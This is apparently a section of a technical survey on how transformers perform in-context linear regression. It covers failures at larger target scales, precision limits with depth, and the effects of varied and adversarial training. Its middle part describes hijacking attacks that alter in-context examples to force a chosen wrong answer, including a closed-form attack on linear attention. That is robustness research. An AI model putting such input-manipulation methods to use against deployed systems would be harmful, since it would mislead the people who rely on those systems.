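The strongest evidence against an exact algorithm comes from *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), which trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless problems with 20 examples in 5 dimensions. Every data matrix $X$ had a largest singular value of 5 and a condition number of 5. At test time, the paper changed only the size of the hidden weights, and therefore of the targets. The eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ did not change, so gradient descent with a step size $\eta < 2/5^2 = 0.08$ still converges.

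When the scale grew tenfold, the transformer's squared error grew by a factor of $10^8$. After a fixed number of steps, the error of any candidate algorithm would have grown by a factor of 100. The step-size argument can't explain the remaining factor of a million, because the curvature didn't change.

One explanation for the failure is that the network approximates an algorithm only within its training range. Softmax transformers multiply imprecisely. The paper proves that one layer with a single softmax head can't square its inputs exactly for all values, and an 8-layer transformer trained only to multiply pairs of numbers reached a squared error of about $10^{-6}$. An approximate multiplication that works for typical numbers can be far off for numbers ten times as large. However, a network that does something quite different could also fail this way, so the experiment rules out exact algorithms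 but doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The transformers' precision is also limited within the training range. The paper trained transformers with up to 64 layers. At first, their error fell faster with more layers than gradient descent's error fell with more steps, as in the experiments of Fu and colleagues. The gains then shrank, and 64 layers did hardly better than 32. The best error was about $10^{-8}$, while ordinary 32-bit arithmetic allows about $10^{-14}$. Hill and colleagues likewise found that once there were more examples than dimensions, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude below their transformer's, even on data like that seen in training.

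The plateau mainly shows that greater depth does not improve accuracy indefinitely. The 2025 paper takes it as a sign that transformers don't learn gradient descent, but the paper's own multiplication result weakens that conclusion, since gradient descent with imprecise multiplications would also stop improving.

The paper's gated convolution model multiplies exactly and repeats a learned gradient descent step. On problems with larger targets, its error increased 10,000 times less than the transformer's. However, it was trained on the successive estimates of gradient descent, while the transformer was trained only on the correct answers. The result therefore shows that a network can learn the algorithm from worked examples. Even with the right architecture, ordinary training stopped at an error of about $10^{-5}$, and reaching errors near the limit of numerical precision required a special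 procedure that reduces the random variation between training batches.

### Adversarial examples

An adversary can look for the most damaging changes instead of scaling everything. Anwar and colleagues studied hijacking attacks, in which the adversary alters some examples to make the network output a chosen wrong answer $y_{\text{bad}}$. If two predictors run the same algorithm, an attack on one should produce the same wrong answer from the other.

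For a single linear attention layer, one example is enough. The layer predicts $\sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top B x_q$, so the adversary can replace the first example's input with any $x_{\text{adv}}$ and solve for its target:

$$y_{\text{adv}} = \frac{y_{\text{bad}} - \sum_{i \ge 2} y_i\, x_i^\top B x_q}{x_{\text{adv}}^\top B x_q}.$$

Least squares has the same weakness because it is also linear in the targets, so being easy to hijack is not evidence against either method.

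In the 8-layer GPT-2-type transformers, by contrast, changing a single input was usually enough to force the answer the attacker chose, but attacks on the targets generally required changing several. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, moving a least-squares prediction by the typical difference between two tasks' answers requires shifting one target by about 40, nine times the size of a typical target. The network apparently doesn't respond in proportion to a target that extreme, which agrees with the failure on larger targets. But the attacks came from a gradient-based search, which may have missed some that would work.

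Anwar and colleagues then tested whether attacks built against one predictor worked on others. Attacks built from the formula for one gradient step raised the error of GPT-2-type networks but didn't produce the answer the attacker chose. This confirms that those networks don't run a single gradient step, as their low error had already shown. Attacks on least squares led some of the transformers to predictions similar to those of least squares, but attacks on transformers gave predictions far from those of least squares. The gap grew as the chosen answer moved further from the true one. The transformers seem to share some weaknesses with least squares and to have others of their own.

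The study compared the transformers only with one step of gradient descent and exact least squares. An attack on GD++ or on twenty steps of gradient descent might transfer much better, but nobody has reported that test. The researchers also acknowledge that their evidence is not mechanistic. Attacks often fail to transfer between large networks that differ only in their random seeds, as an earlier section described. Such networks could run different algorithms, or the same one with different errors on unusual inputs.

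### What changes when the training changes

If a network fails on data it has never seen, one remedy is to include more varied data in training. For a single linear layer this helps less than one might hope. Zhang and colleagues proved that a layer trained on the exponentially distributed variances still fails, because it has to use one multiplier for every task. With very many examples, a multiplier $b$ leaves an error of

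$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda(1 - b\lambda)^2] = 1 - 4b + 6b^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $b = 1/3$. On average, the predictions are then a third of the correct size, and a third of the squared error remains. This is still a large improvement on the layer trained with the identity as covariance, whose $b$ is close to 1 and whose error is 3, three times that of always answering zero. Varied training makes the step safer without making it adapt to the task.

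Standard transformers can gain more from training on varied data. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained on random covariances did better on high-variance tests than those trained on the identity, but still fell short of least squares at 9 times the variance. Hill and colleagues trained a network on inputs scaled by 1, 2 or 3 and found that its errors at other scales grew much less. They don't explain how the network does this. Measuring its error layer by layer at each scale could show whether it takes smaller steps everywhere or estimates the scale from the examples.

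Bordelon and colleagues rotated the input covariance at random for every training task. The eigenvalues stay the same, but the high-variance directions move, so a preconditioner fitted to particular directions does not carry over from one task to the next. If a network trained on variances of 1 and 0.1 along two fixed directions is given a task with the two swapped, its first layer multiplies the weight error by 0.9 in one direction and by −9 in the other. Random rotations prevent the network from learning that preconditioner and are meant to push it towards generic gradient descent.

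Pretraining on varied tasks can also protect against a change in the task distribution. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) studies nonlinear regression tasks of varying smoothness, where smoother functions are easier to learn. It proves that a transformer pretrained on a mixture of these tasks adapts to the difficulty of a new task and reaches the best possible rate for it. In its experiments, errors under the original and shifted task distributions stayed close. This shift is in the targets, and theory suggests such shifts are easier to tolerate than shifts in the inputs.

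Adversarial training changes the learned method most. Anwar and colleagues trained 8-layer transformers on sequences with one or three examples altered to force a wrong answer. The networks became much harder to hijack, and training against three altered examples also protected them against seven. Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training to an ordinarily trained network worked about as well as 500,000 steps from scratch. Accuracy on unaltered data fell moderately when the attacks changed targets, and hardly at all when they changed inputs. Since a single altered target is enough to hijack least squares, a network that resists such attacks has moved further from least squares, even if its predictions on ordinary data remain almost the same.
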